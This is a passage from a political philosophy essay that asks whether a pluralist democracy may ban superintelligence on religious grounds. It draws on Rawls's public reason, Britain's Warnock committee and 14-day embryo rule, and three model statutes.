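# Public Reason and Religious Grounds for Banning Superintelligence

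## The question, and three model laws

Public reason is the requirement that laws, or at least the most basic of them, rest on reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces the idea's roots to Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant. Much of its present influence comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, especially his book *Political Liberalism* (1993) and his essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Legislators faced the problem of justifying laws to citizens with different beliefs in the 1980s, when Britain debated research on human embryos, and again from 1997 over human cloning. The same problem now arises for superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful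 technologies, published a call to prohibit its development, which more than 70,000 people have signed.

A government could ban superintelligence because it fears an accident, or because most voters believe that God forbids human beings to make a mind greater than their own. The question is whether a democracy whose citizens disagree about religion may act on the second reason. This is a question about the reasons for a law, since the text of the ban could be the same either way.

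### Why the reasons might matter

For many purposes the reasons behind a law make no difference. A speed limit saves the same number of lives whatever the minister's reasons for proposing it. But the state also enforces laws by threatening punishment. A researcher who trains a forbidden system risks a fine, the loss of her laboratory or prison, whether or not she shares the beliefs of the people who voted for the ban. If she asks why she may not do her work, and the state answers that the system could escape control and kill people, she may think the danger exaggerated, but she has evidence to examine and a worry she already understands. If the state answers that God forbids it, and she has no religion or a different one, she has little reason to obey except the threat of punishment.

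Charles Larmore, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, describes this as a failure of respect. Bringing people into line by threat alone treats them as objects, and respect requires principles as justifiable to them as to the people who impose them. *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society* (1993), by Robert Audi, adds that people tend to resent coercion when its grounds could not move them even if they were rational and well informed. On his view, part of the purpose of a liberal society is to spare its citizens that resentment.

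A theological reason may still be a good one. If God does forbid superintelligence, that is presumably the most important fact about it. *Religion and Political Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes clear that philosophers who want limits on religious reasons do not usually deny that such a reason could be sound. They disagree with their critics over when a reason can justify coercing people who reject it. The critics think a law can be legitimate even when some reasonable citizens are in no position to see why. They point out that laws protecting religious freedom also bind people whose own faith gives them no reason to accept those laws.

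### Four terms

A comprehensive doctrine, in Rawls's sense, is a religious or secular view about what is valuable in life as a whole, not just in politics. Examples include Catholicism and utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare.

Reasonable pluralism is lasting disagreement about religion and morality among people who reason well and are willing to cooperate fairly. Rawls describes such disagreement as the normal result of free institutions. It lasts because evidence conflicts, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their life experiences affect how they judge. On this account, disagreement about God doesn't come from ignorance, so a government can't expect to end it through education and must legislate for people who will go on disagreeing.

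The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* defines a coercive law L as publicly justified if and only if each member i of the public P has sufficient reason R<sub>i</sub> to endorse it. The subscript leaves open whether everyone must have the same reason, and philosophers disagree about that. A reason is sufficient for a person when it counts in favour of the law from her standpoint and is not defeated by other considerations. Having sufficient reason is different from consenting, because theorists ask what a citizen would have reason to accept if she were better informed and thought more carefully. An opinion poll therefore cannot settle whether a law is justified. A reason that everyone shares may also be insufficient. Nearly everyone has reason to avoid a catastrophe, but that reason would not justify a ban if a system of licences prevented the catastrophe as reliably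 and left people freer.

A theological premise is a claim whose truth depends on God, revelation or religious authority, and which someone uses to argue for a law. It is close to the opposite of what Audi calls a secular reason, which is roughly one whose force does not depend evidentially on God's existence, theological considerations or the word of a religious authority.

The test is whether an argument depends on a theological premise, and its vocabulary is a poor guide to that. Audi discusses the argument that contraception is wrong because it thwarts the natural end of intercourse. The argument uses no religious language, yet it is hard to see why thwarting a natural end should matter morally unless patterns in nature reveal what God intends. If no other answer works, the argument has an unstated theological premise. On the other hand, many people who argue that suicide is wrong because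 it takes an innocent life have inherited the argument from the belief that only God may take life away. Someone who has never held that belief can still find the argument persuasive, so a religious origin does not by itself make a premise theological. The claim that human beings should not make their own superiors could turn out to depend on theology or only to have a religious origin.

### Four places where religion can stand behind a law

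Religion can be a voter's private motive for supporting a law, a speaker's public argument for it, or the official rationale that the legislature adopts. It can also be the only rationale strong enough to support the law, even if the preamble gives others.

Sunday closing laws show the difference. A churchgoer may vote to shut the shops because of the commandment to keep the Sabbath, and her minister may preach in favour of the bill. If the law also gives shop workers a dependable day off with their families, an atheist shopkeeper who has to close can still find a reason for it that does not depend on religious belief, so her neighbours' motives need not trouble her much. That changes if the legislature's stated aim is to make her keep the Sabbath.

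Canada had both sorts of law. In *R. v. Big M Drug Mart Ltd* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the federal Lord's Day Act because its purpose was to compel observance of the Christian Sabbath. The judges held that a government may not make people give up harmless acts because of what those acts mean in someone else's religion. A year later, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Sunday Shopping*, the same court upheld an Ontario law that also closed shops on Sundays, because its purpose was to give retail workers common holidays. The judges rejected the challengers' claim that this purpose was a disguise for Sunday observance. The comparison is imperfect because the Ontario law exempted certain shops that closed on Saturdays instead, and the court gave that exemption great weight. Still, the court reached opposite results on much the same restriction when the rationale was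 different.

A legislature can fix a religious official rationale by redrafting it, provided that a good secular reason is available. Otherwise, redrafting only hides the problem. If every shop worker already had a guaranteed day of rest, and a common day off brought no further benefit, the commandment would be the only reason left for the closing law, even if the legislature added a new preamble about family life.

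In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a citizen named Rick votes for a referendum measure that would criminalise homosexual relations. He thinks the only persuasive case for it depends on an order of nature established by God. He offers voters who do not share his faith other arguments, some of them secular, that he doubts. A debate can therefore include many secular arguments for a law even if its supporters believe none of them.

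Even philosophers who favour restraint in using religious reasons mostly do not object to religious motives for voting or to religious sermons, as long as the citizen believes a plausible secular case exists and is prepared to offer it. Audi, who is stricter, thinks a citizen who supports a restrictive law should also have a secular reason that would be enough to move her on its own. On either view, the hard case is a law with no adequate secular rationale, and the dispute is over whether religious reasons alone can justify it.

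### The three laws

Three imaginary statutes show how that question applies to superintelligence. Each bans building it and has a single official rationale.

| Model law | How long it lasts | Official rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Safety moratorium | Until scientists show that superintelligence is safe and controllable | "Superintelligence could escape human control and do catastrophic harm." |
| Self-government ban | Permanently | "Human beings must keep the power to rule themselves, and they would lose it to superintelligence even if it did them no other harm." |
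| Theological ban | Permanently | "To build a mind greater than the human mind offends God and usurps the place that God gave to human beings." |

The self-government ban and the theological ban forbid the same act for the same length of time. Inspectors would close the same laboratories, and courts would impose the same sentences. If only one of the two laws is legitimate, the difference must lie in the reasons for them.

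The safety moratorium resembles the appeal published by the Future of Life Institute, except that its end depends only on safety. The appeal's signatories want the prohibition to stay until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and also strong public support. Voters can withhold support for any reason, including a religious one. A statute on those terms could remain in force after every doubt about safety was resolved because a majority thought the project impious, even if the text never mentioned religion. The model law therefore omits the public support condition.

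If the scientists show conclusively that a superintelligence will stay within the limits its operators set and do what they tell it, the safety moratorium lapses that day. A legislator who wants to keep the ban then needs grounds other than the risk of accidents.

Supporters of the self-government ban would still have reasons for it if superintelligence were proved safe, because they can object to the power it would give its operators. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one company or ministry would give that company or ministry enormous power over everybody else, and better controls would increase that power. Even if the system answered to an elected parliament, members who could not follow its reasoning might come to approve whatever it recommended, until elections changed very little. The Future of Life Institute lists disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties and dignity,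 alongside human extinction, among the worries that led to its appeal. People who ask for a pause on grounds of safety therefore often have concerns that a proof of safety would not resolve.

It is less clear whether those concerns justify a permanent ban. Democracies already hand decisions to judges and central bankers whose work most voters cannot check, but they keep the power to take those decisions back. An opponent of the ban could say that a people who chose to rely on superintelligence in the same way would be exercising self-government, and that a law meant to bind every later generation would restrict it. Supporters would have to reply that relying on superintelligence is different because nobody could reverse it. That claim may be wrong, but it is about institutions and human habits, so citizens of any faith can look for evidence on it.

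Neither the scientists' proof nor a proof that self-government could survive would remove the grounds for the theological ban, because an obedient machine in a flourishing democracy might offend God as much as a dangerous one. A citizen who rejects the theological premise therefore cannot end the ban by proposing an experiment or a safeguard. The ban would end only if people's beliefs about God changed or a different group gained the majority.

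A religious legislator who foresees this trouble might vote for the self-government ban instead and keep quiet about God. If she thinks the self-government argument is strong, she has an adequate secular rationale, and her religious motive does little to weaken the case for the law. If she thinks that argument is weak but votes for the law because the theological one convinces her, she is in Rick's position, since she is supporting a secular law that she believes only a religious reason could justify.

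### Moral legitimacy and legal validity

Each model law raises two questions. Would a court uphold it, and may a state rightly force people to obey it? The first is about legal validity, or whether a rule counts as law in a particular legal system, and the second is about moral legitimacy, or whether the use of power behind the rule is justifiable. The English jurist John Austin drew this distinction in 1832: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*). But natural lawyers often make morality one of the sources of valid law, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Validity* explains, so a bad enough statute may fail legally as well as morally.

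The Lord's Day Act shows that whether a law is constitutional and whether it is morally right can be separate questions. The Canadian Parliament passed the Act in 1906, and the Supreme Court of Canada struck it down in 1985 because its purpose was religious. The Court held that judges must look for a law's purpose at the time of its enactment, so the Act already had that purpose during the decades when prosecutors enforced it as valid law. It became unconstitutional because Canada added a charter of rights to its constitution in 1982. But if it was wrong to make non-Christians keep the Christian Sabbath, it was already wrong in 1906.

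A law can also be invalid despite having a good reason behind it. The judges in the same case observed that an act with the secular aim of a uniform day of rest would have been a provincial matter, so the federal Parliament might have lacked the power to pass it under the criminal law. A court could likewise strike down a safety moratorium that every citizen had reason to accept, if the wrong legislature had enacted it.

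The separation applies to citizens as well as statutes. Rawls insists that the duty to offer one another acceptable reasons is a moral duty, not a legal one, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech. A voter who supports the theological ban solely because of her faith breaks no law. Someone who holds Rawls's view may think this voter wrongs her fellow citizens, but must still defend her right to say what she believes and to vote for it.

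## Britain's embryo law and the 14-day rule, 1982–1990

Several years before Rawls published *Political Liberalism*, Britain had to make law for citizens who disagreed about the moral standing of human embryos. The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. IVF also gave scientists human embryos that they could study in a dish and then destroy. The junior health minister Lord Glenarthur told the House of Lords that the birth had caused wonder and hope, along with some disquiet about where the technology might lead (Hansard, 1984).

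In July 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under Mary Warnock, a moral philosopher and former headmistress. Its members came from a wide range of professions and included the embryologist Anne McLaren and the theologian Anthony Dyson. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) recalled that Britain then had an elaborate system for controlling research on live animals, even as embryos, but none for research on human embryos.

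### What the churches told the committee

Nearly 300 organisations and specialists sent evidence, and members of the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) examined 97 submissions on embryo research from organisations and counted 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 with no clear position.

The Catholic bishops of Great Britain argued that conception begins the life of "a human being with potential", not of a potential human being. The Baptist Union and two Presbyterian churches were willing to consider research that directly benefited the embryo or left it a chance of implantation. A committee of the Scottish Episcopal Church thought an agent could consent to research on the embryo's behalf. The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis held that an embryo's value rises gradually between conception and birth. It accepted research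 at the very earliest stages if the research was meant to prevent suffering and had a good prospect of eventually saving lives.

Both believers and secular bodies were divided. The Association of Liberal Lawyers wanted the law to treat the foetus as a human life from conception, and the law faculty at Southampton wanted a ban on experiments. The Catholic bishops' argument about conception has no explicit theological premise. An atheist can consider whether a new human life begins at conception, and whether such a life matters as much as an adult's. The Baptist Union's response to the finished report was more openly theological, describing the embryo's potential personhood as "given by God".

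### A different question

Many witnesses, and some members of the committee, first asked when life begins. Warnock thought the answer did not settle anything, since everyone agreed that an embryo is alive and human, as are eggs and sperm. Others asked whether the embryo is a person. She followed the philosopher John Locke in treating "person" as a legal term, so anyone who calls an embryo a person has already decided how the law or morality should treat it. In its report of July 1984, the committee therefore went "straight to the question of how it is right to treat the human embryo".

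John Harris, a philosopher who favoured embryo research, called this an evasion, arguing that a discussion of what makes something a person is already a discussion of how to treat it. Harris had a point, since someone who believes that an embryo is the moral equal of a child cannot set that belief aside when deciding how to treat embryos.

The committee had practical reasons for leaving the embryo's status open. Even members who held the same moral views disagreed about the basis for them. The government had also told the committee to leave abortion alone, and Hammond-Browning adds that a definite ruling on the embryo's status could have upset the law on abortion. If embryos had full moral status from conception, Parliament would have had to reconsider the Abortion Act of 1967. If they had none until birth, the Act's time limits would have made little sense.

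### Why fourteen days

The committee's majority thought the benefits of research were too great to give up, since it had already helped infertile couples and might reduce inherited disease. This was a utilitarian argument, but Warnock did not think a utilitarian rule based on pain was enough. Research destroys early embryos even though they feel nothing, and she thought destruction was a harm if anything was. A rule against causing pain would also allow a scientist to keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she believed no one would tolerate. The law needed some limit on how far an embryo could develop in the laboratory.

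The majority based its limit on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears about two weeks after fertilisation and marks where the body's main axis will form. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so the streak is a sign that a particular individual has begun to develop. Warnock argued that before this stage the connection between a few cells and any future baby was extremely remote.

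A limit defined only by the streak would have been hard to police. The committee wanted to make it a crime to keep an embryo alive past the limit, so researchers and inspectors had to know exactly when that was. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's explanation: "Everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." She denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily. The Medical Research Council, which funds research in Britain, had already proposed 14 days, although other bodies suggested 21 days or the moment before implantation.

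The majority also thought the law should set a limit even though people would keep disputing its grounds. Following the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, Warnock held that a moral society has to treat some acts as intolerable, and that its members will come into conflict over which ones. People can live with contradictory moral opinions, but a law has to be definite and apply to everyone. The committee wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

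The case for having a clear limit is stronger than the case for setting it at 14 days. Almost anyone who accepts embryo research has reason to want a limit that inspectors can enforce. Warnock called the choice of 14 days intuitive and perhaps sentimental. Harris objected that the primitive streak makes no difference to an embryo's potential, since it only reveals how many human beings might develop. The British Humanist Society opposed any time limit, arguing that one short enough to restrain scientists would obstruct legitimate research, and that one beyond their technical reach would be irrelevant.

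### The dissents

Three members rejected research that destroyed embryos because they held that it was wrong to create something that could become a human person and then deliberately destroy it. Warnock replied that an egg will also become a person if certain conditions are met, and that nobody has a duty to supply those conditions in every case. The dissenters' supporters answered that scientists had deliberately brought these embryos into existence. Warnock pointed to the scientists' good motives, but conceded that the two sides had reached "a point of no reconciliation". In a second written dissent, other members accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but objected to creating embryos for research.

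The anti-abortion organisation LIFE called these objections "woefully weak-kneed" because the dissenters had avoided basing their case on strict principle. It also accused the committee of treating the pro-life case dishonestly.

### Parliament changes its mind

Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill in December 1984. According to the prime minister's *Reply from the Rt Hon Mrs Margaret Thatcher MP to Constituents* (1985), the bill would stop research on human embryos and require doctors to get a minister's authority for each woman they treated with IVF. On 15 February 1985 it passed its second reading, the first vote on a bill's general principles, by 238 to 66. Hansard (1985) lists support from Labour, Liberal, Scottish National and Conservative members.

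Hansard (1985) records petitions on both sides. More than a thousand people from Kettering affirmed that a newly fertilised embryo is "a real, living individual human being" and asked for a ban. Petitioners against the bill complained that it accepted "the view of a minority of the population". Their complaint resembles the later demand for public reasons, but it depends on how many people held the view, so it would no longer have applied if most people had come to share the Kettering petitioners' belief.

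The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) predicted that the vote had probably destroyed the committee's chance of shaping the law. But a bill from an individual MP usually needs the government's help to find enough parliamentary time. Most of the Cabinet had abstained (The Spectator, *Save Life and the Bill*, 1985), and Powell's bill never completed its stages. His allies in a cross-party pro-life group brought a similar bill to the Lords in 1989. According to Hansard (1989), this bill would have let a woman have her spare embryos frozen for later use, and any she did not need would have been left to die. Its supporters therefore objected mainly to experiments on embryos, not to every practice that led to embryos' deaths.

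The government eventually introduced its own bill, and members could vote on embryo research according to conscience. The bill went first to the Lords, where twenty-six Church of England bishops sit by right of office, so one church has a direct vote on laws that bind citizens of every faith. One of the bishops, John Habgood, the Archbishop of York and a former physiologist, spoke in favour of allowing research. On 8 February 1990 peers backed research by 234 votes to 80.

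On 23 April 1990 the Commons voted 366 to 195 against an amendment that would have banned embryo research, according to the Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law later that year, allowed licensed research for purposes such as the study of infertility and congenital disease, but only until the primitive streak appeared or 14 days had passed, whichever came first.

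Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the reversal to scientists who campaigned together while their religious opponents became more divided. Supporters of research had said little about genetic disease in the early debates, but by the end their speeches often centred on it. People of any faith can understand preventing disease as a reason, but whether it is strong enough to justify embryo research depends on what one thinks an embryo is.

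### Shared reasons, public feeling or compromise

Some of the reasons for the Act were shared. Warnock reported that nearly everyone wanted legislation. The public wanted to know that no horrors were going on in laboratories, and scientists wanted protection from private prosecutions. These are good reasons for licences and inspectors, but they do not justify destroying embryos to a citizen who thinks an embryo has the moral standing of a child. She may want a cure for genetic disease as much as anyone, but in her view the wrong of killing defeats that reason, just as it would if the experiments used children. By the definition of public justification given earlier, she has no sufficient reason to endorse permitting the research.

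Public feeling played a larger part in the committee's advice on surrogacy. In the 1960s the judge Patrick Devlin had argued that the law should enforce a society's common morality because that morality holds the society together. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that enforcement could do more harm than the practice it suppressed. The committee came close to Devlin's position on commercial surrogacy, in which agencies arrange for paid women to carry babies for others. Warnock admitted that the harms were hard to specify. She defended a ban on the agencies mainly by arguing that people did not want to live in a society that traded in pregnancies, and Parliament banned them in 1985. People did not agree to the same extent about embryos. Public anxiety could support some limit on embryo research, but it could not show whether to allow research up to 14 days or ban it entirely.

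The 14-day rule is easier to understand as a compromise. Researchers accepted inspection and the threat of prosecution, and embryos gained new legal protection. But the two sides gave up very different things. The bioethicist Sarah Chan, whom Hammond-Browning quotes, observes that scientists could do most of the useful research within the limit. Their opponents had to give up the principle that nobody may destroy an embryo for research. Warnock acknowledged that there was no halfway position between limited research and no research, so only people who already accepted that some research was permissible could negotiate the number of days.

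A compromise can still be a fair way to legislate if the losers have reason to accept how the decision was made. Opponents of research gave evidence, published their dissents and voted freely in Parliament, and they could campaign to change the law afterwards. Warnock hoped for a rule to which "whatever their mental reservations, everyone would be prepared to consent". Opponents who consent in this way may have reason to obey the Act but not to think it just, since those who count each embryo as a human life see the limit as permitting killing. In a 2007 speech to the Lords, reprinted in *Key Speeches by David Alton*, Alton said that two million human embryos had been destroyed or experimented on since 1990.

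### Warnock on religion and law

Warnock noticed that the people who felt most certain about these questions often belonged to a religion, although it was not always clear what their religion required in such new cases. She feared that politicians would mistake the views of the most vocal people for those of the public. But she also thought nobody should have to disregard their own feelings of right and wrong, even if the law did not end up reflecting them. Under this approach, a committee treats religious convictions as part of the country's moral opinion but gives them no special authority. Warnock later defended separating religious authority from lawmaking in her book *Dishonest to God: On Keeping Religion Out of Politics* (2010).

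Warnock's 1985 essay contrasts an open-minded majority with "the committed and the fanatical", which is unfair to some of her own witnesses. The Reform and Liberal rabbis were committed to a religion, yet Hammond-Browning found no other submission that stated the committee's eventual position as clearly as theirs.

In 2026, members of the House of Lords held up the Warnock committee as a model for AI, and its method can be applied to the three model laws. A similar committee could treat the theological objection to superintelligence as evidence of moral feeling. If that feeling were as widespread as the feeling against commercial surrogacy, the committee might recommend a permanent ban, but the ban's official rationale would be public sentiment instead of God's will. The safety moratorium leaves more to negotiate, since the parties could bargain over what counts as proof of safety and who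 should judge it.

Supporters of the theological ban might gain more from a compromise than opponents of embryo research did. They object only to a mind greater than the human mind, so a law that permitted AI only up to the human level would give them everything they asked for. It would also satisfy supporters of the self-government ban, though the two groups would still disagree about the official rationale.

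### How the limit has held

For many years the limit hardly restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for 14 days. In 2015 Hammond-Browning wrote that nobody was seriously calling for an extension. Techniques have since improved, and according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day guideline in May 2021, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reported. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a limit of 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* lists a better understanding of miscarriage and genetic conditions among the hoped-for benefits.

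One of the committee's original reasons for the 14-day limit was the need for a clear line, but this is no argument against the proposal, because inspectors can check a 28-day limit just as easily. Another was the appearance of the primitive streak. This is a reason to oppose the change if the beginning of an individual matters morally, because an embryo passes that stage long before day 28. People who always thought the streak irrelevant don't have this reason to stop at 14 days.

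The law still set the limit at 14 days in early December 2026. The Nuffield Council had planned to publish a full review that autumn, after consulting more than 100 people at a citizens' summit. On 3 December it updated its *Public dialogue* page, where it still asks whether it is time to revisit the rule. Visitors can listen to nine fictional conversations about this question, including one in which a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and the role of their Christian faith.

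## Rawls's limits on religious reasons, 1993–1997

Warnock hoped that everyone would consent to the embryo law "whatever their mental reservations", but she did not offer a general theory of why the losing side should regard the result as binding. Rawls offered one, first in *Political Liberalism* and then in his 1997 essay. He argued that people who lose a vote on a fundamental question have a moral duty to accept the law, even if they think it mistaken, when the winners relied on reasons that the losers could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. In his view, theological premises do not meet this standard, so the winners may not rely on them.

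### From disagreement to a duty

Rawls begins with the burdens of judgment, his term for the causes of disagreement among people who reason well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conflicting evidence, differences in weighting and life experience, vague concepts, considerations on both sides that make an overall assessment difficult, and the limited number of values that any institution can accommodate. Two people could agree that humans should not play God and still disagree about whether training a very capable AI system counts as playing God, because the concept is vague.

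The burdens of judgment explain why disagreement lasts, but a believer could accept them and still conclude that the true religion ought to govern. So Rawls also needs a moral premise, which he puts into his definition of a reasonable person. Reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. They also accept what the burdens of judgment imply for the use of political power. They may still believe that their own religion is true and others false, but Rawls holds that they will think it unreasonable to use the state to repress other reasonable doctrines, even if they have the votes to do it.

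Under Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, terms are fair only if the people proposing them believe that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably agree to them. Agreement does not count if it comes from domination, manipulation, or a social position that leaves people little choice. Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but he could not accept Calvin's reasons as Calvin's equal.

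An atheist can likewise understand the theological argument for a ban, but Freeman (2020) explains in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason* that citizens must share public reasons, not just understand them. Not every shared reason is a public one. Everybody has reason to wash their clothes, Freeman observes, but clean clothes are not a political value. Public reasons come from the interests people have as citizens, such as security, equal liberties, opportunities and an adequate social minimum.

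From reciprocity Rawls derives a principle of legitimacy. In the 1997 version, citizens exercise political power properly only when they meet two conditions:

1. They sincerely believe that the reasons they would give for their political actions, if they were stating them as government officials, are sufficient.
2. They reasonably think that other citizens might also reasonably accept those reasons.

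Rick, the voter who defends a law with secular arguments that he doubts, fails the first condition. A legislator who openly defends the theological ban by appealing to God's will fails the second. Rawls expects that citizens who meet both conditions will still disagree, and then the majority decides. The law binds the minority because they can see that the majority argued and voted on grounds suited to equal citizens.

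The duty of civility, which is moral rather than legal, follows from this principle. If power is proper only when such reasons exist, citizens who ask the state to use it owe one another an explanation of how political values support what they want.

Rawls says that a value used to justify a policy must belong to a political conception of justice, a set of principles for society's main institutions that people can state without relying on any one religion or philosophy. Every acceptable conception lists basic rights and liberties, gives them special priority over the general good and ideals of human excellence, and ensures that people have the means to use them. It must also be complete, meaning that its values can be ordered to answer nearly every fundamental question. Someone who says that superintelligence threatens "dignity" must therefore explain what dignity means for citizens and how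 it ranks against other values, such as freedom of research, before she has given a public reason. Rawls allows Catholic ideas of the common good if their supporters express them in political values.

### Whom the duty binds

The duty applies in what Rawls calls the public political forum, which includes judges deciding cases, legislators and other officials, and candidates for office and the people who run their campaigns. Rawls holds judges to it most strictly. He says ordinary citizens should think of themselves as if they were legislators, ask which laws they would support and for what reasons, and reject politicians who ignore public reason.

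Churches, universities, scientific societies and newspapers lie outside the forum. A bishop who preaches against superintelligence in his cathedral does not have to give public reasons, and neither does a computer scientist who writes a book urging humanity to build its successor. But a bishop who sits in Parliament has a legislator's duty to give them. On Rawls's view, Archbishop Habgood had this duty when he spoke for embryo research in the House of Lords.

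Even in the forum, the duty covers only constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that constitutional essentials include the structure of government, the rules of the political process and the basic rights of citizens. Basic justice concerns the distribution of other important resources, such as income and wealth. When a question involves neither, Rawls allows citizens and legislators to vote according to their wider religious or philosophical views.

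### The proviso and Martin Luther King

In 1993 Rawls was more cautious about religious arguments in the public forum than he was in 1997. He had in mind the abolitionists, many of whom condemned slavery as contrary to God's law, and Martin Luther King. He accepted their appeals to religion if they thought, or would have thought on reflection, that political values such as equality needed religious support to prevail. This made religious argument acceptable mainly as a remedy for serious injustice.

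By 1997 Rawls had dropped that restriction. Under the proviso, citizens may introduce a religious or secular doctrine at any time, as long as proper political reasons follow "in due course". Those reasons must be enough to support whatever the doctrine was said to support. In a July 1998 letter to his editor, included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), Rawls called the essay "by far the best statement" of his ideas on the subject. He added that, except for fundamentalism, the major religions can support constitutional democracy even though they rest on the authority of a church or a sacred text.

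Rawls thought religious argument could do some good. When people argue over public money for church schools, each side may suspect that the other does not really accept the constitution. If they explain how their deepest beliefs lead them to support it, they may trust one another more. Rawls would let a politician cite the parable of the Good Samaritan in favour of a programme to help the poor, if she also justifies the programme in political terms.

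Rawls is vague about how the proviso works. He asks whether the public reasons must be given on the same day or later, and who must give them. His answer is that citizens must work this out in practice and in good faith. He sets no standard for the religious argument itself, which need not be logical or supported by evidence.

Rawls holds that the abolitionists and King met the proviso because their religious doctrines supported basic constitutional values, as they said. He admits he does not know whether they saw themselves as fulfilling it, only that they could have. King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) makes this easy to believe. King cited Augustine and Aquinas on the law of God, but he also called a law unjust when a majority imposes it on a minority without obeying it itself, or when the minority had no vote in making it. An atheist can apply both tests, and they come close to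 reciprocity. Sandel (1994), reviewing *Political Liberalism*, asked how Rawls could oppose slavery without relying on a comprehensive moral view, and Rawls replied that rejecting slavery is a clear case of securing equal basic liberties.

King's example gives less help to supporters of the theological ban. He wanted equality before the law, which citizens can defend without mentioning God. It's hard to find a political value that corresponds in the same way to the belief that building a greater mind offends God.

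The word "sufficient" in Rawls's proviso creates another difficulty. Suppose a senator argues for a permanent ban on superintelligence because God forbids it for all time, and an ally later adds that nobody knows how to control it. His reason supports a ban only until someone learns how, so they have met the proviso for a temporary ban but not for the permanent one she wants.

If she loses, she can still do what Rawls calls bearing witness. His example is Quakers, who may state the religious basis of their pacifism while accepting that the laws they oppose are legitimate. He also discusses "conjecture", in which a speaker reasons from other people's beliefs to show them that they can endorse a fair political order. The speaker must say openly that he does not share those beliefs. An atheist who told Christians that their own scriptures condemn superintelligence would therefore have to say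 that he does not share their faith, and he would still have to give them a public reason for the ban.

### Abortion and Cardinal Bernardin

In a footnote to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls tried to show that political values could settle even a question as divisive as abortion. He named three: respect for human life, the reproduction of political society over time, and the equality of women. According to Arrell, he declared that on any reasonable balance of these values it would be unreasonable to deny women a right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. Shaw, in *Justice and the Fetus*, calls the example unfortunate because it suggested that anyone who opposed early abortion was also failing in the duties of a citizen.

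In the 1997 essay Rawls took back part of this. He said the footnote expressed his opinion, and "my opinion is not an argument". He also said he had been wrong to leave its purpose in doubt. He still thought a fuller account of the three values might produce a reasonable case for the right, but he did not know whether a decisive case existed. On the revised view, a religious doctrine that denies the right conflicts with public reason only if the political values support the right and no equally reasonable ordering of them supports denying it.

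The revision makes it easier for a religious opponent to satisfy public reason, and Rawls gave an example. In 1986 Joseph Bernardin, the Catholic archbishop of Chicago, argued against legal abortion by appealing to public order. He took this to include public peace, essential protections of human rights, and the commonly accepted moral standards of a community under law. Bernardin also granted that the law should not enforce every moral rule. Rawls declined to judge whether the argument succeeded, but he thought it was "clearly cast in some form of public reason". Bernardin had a religious reason for wanting the law changed, but other citizens could assess his argument without deciding whether Catholicism was true.

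But his argument needs an extra step, because human rights protect a foetus only if the foetus has them. Williams (2015), in *Public reason and prenatal moral status*, thinks Rawls's principles rule that step out. On his interpretation, citizens may say that foetuses do not meet the criteria of political personhood, but may say nothing more about their moral status. The Warnock committee left the status of the embryo open partly to avoid reopening the law on abortion. If Williams is right, citizens who follow Rawls must leave such questions out as a matter of principle, which is a serious loss for people who think the foetus's status decides the whole issue.

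A different problem with the appeal to commonly accepted standards is that a large enough majority could describe almost any religious belief as a common moral standard. The appeal resembles Devlin's defence of a society's shared morality. Rawls's comments on laws against homosexual relations suggest that he would not accept such an appeal. He writes that the main question is whether these laws infringe the civil rights of equal citizens. It does not matter whether believers regard the conduct as sinful or philosophers regard it as unworthy of human beings.

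Rawls adds that Catholics who lose the vote on abortion need not have abortions themselves, may go on arguing, and should not resist the law by force. Being free not to have an abortion does little to satisfy people who object to other people's abortions. A similar freedom would do even less for an opponent of superintelligence, since nobody could opt out of living in a world that contained one.

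### The three model laws

Assuming for now that a ban on superintelligence is a fundamental question, the safety moratorium rests on the right kind of reason, since every citizen has an interest in staying alive. The legislature would still have to show that this reason is sufficient.

A ban on superintelligence meant to protect self-government can be defended by appeal to what Rawls calls political autonomy, meaning citizens' legal independence and their equal share in political power. If superintelligence would permanently deprive people of that share, there is a public reason to forbid it. Opponents of the ban can dispute this prediction and still agree that political autonomy matters.

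The theological ban fails because its official rationale expresses no political value. A religious legislator could still support the self-government ban. Rawls worries that political values might become "puppets" of comprehensive doctrines, but he tests for this only by asking whether the resulting order of values is unreasonable. If her faith leads her to rank self-government above faster medical progress, and that ranking is reasonable on political grounds, its religious origin does not count against it.

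### Whether a technology ban is a fundamental question

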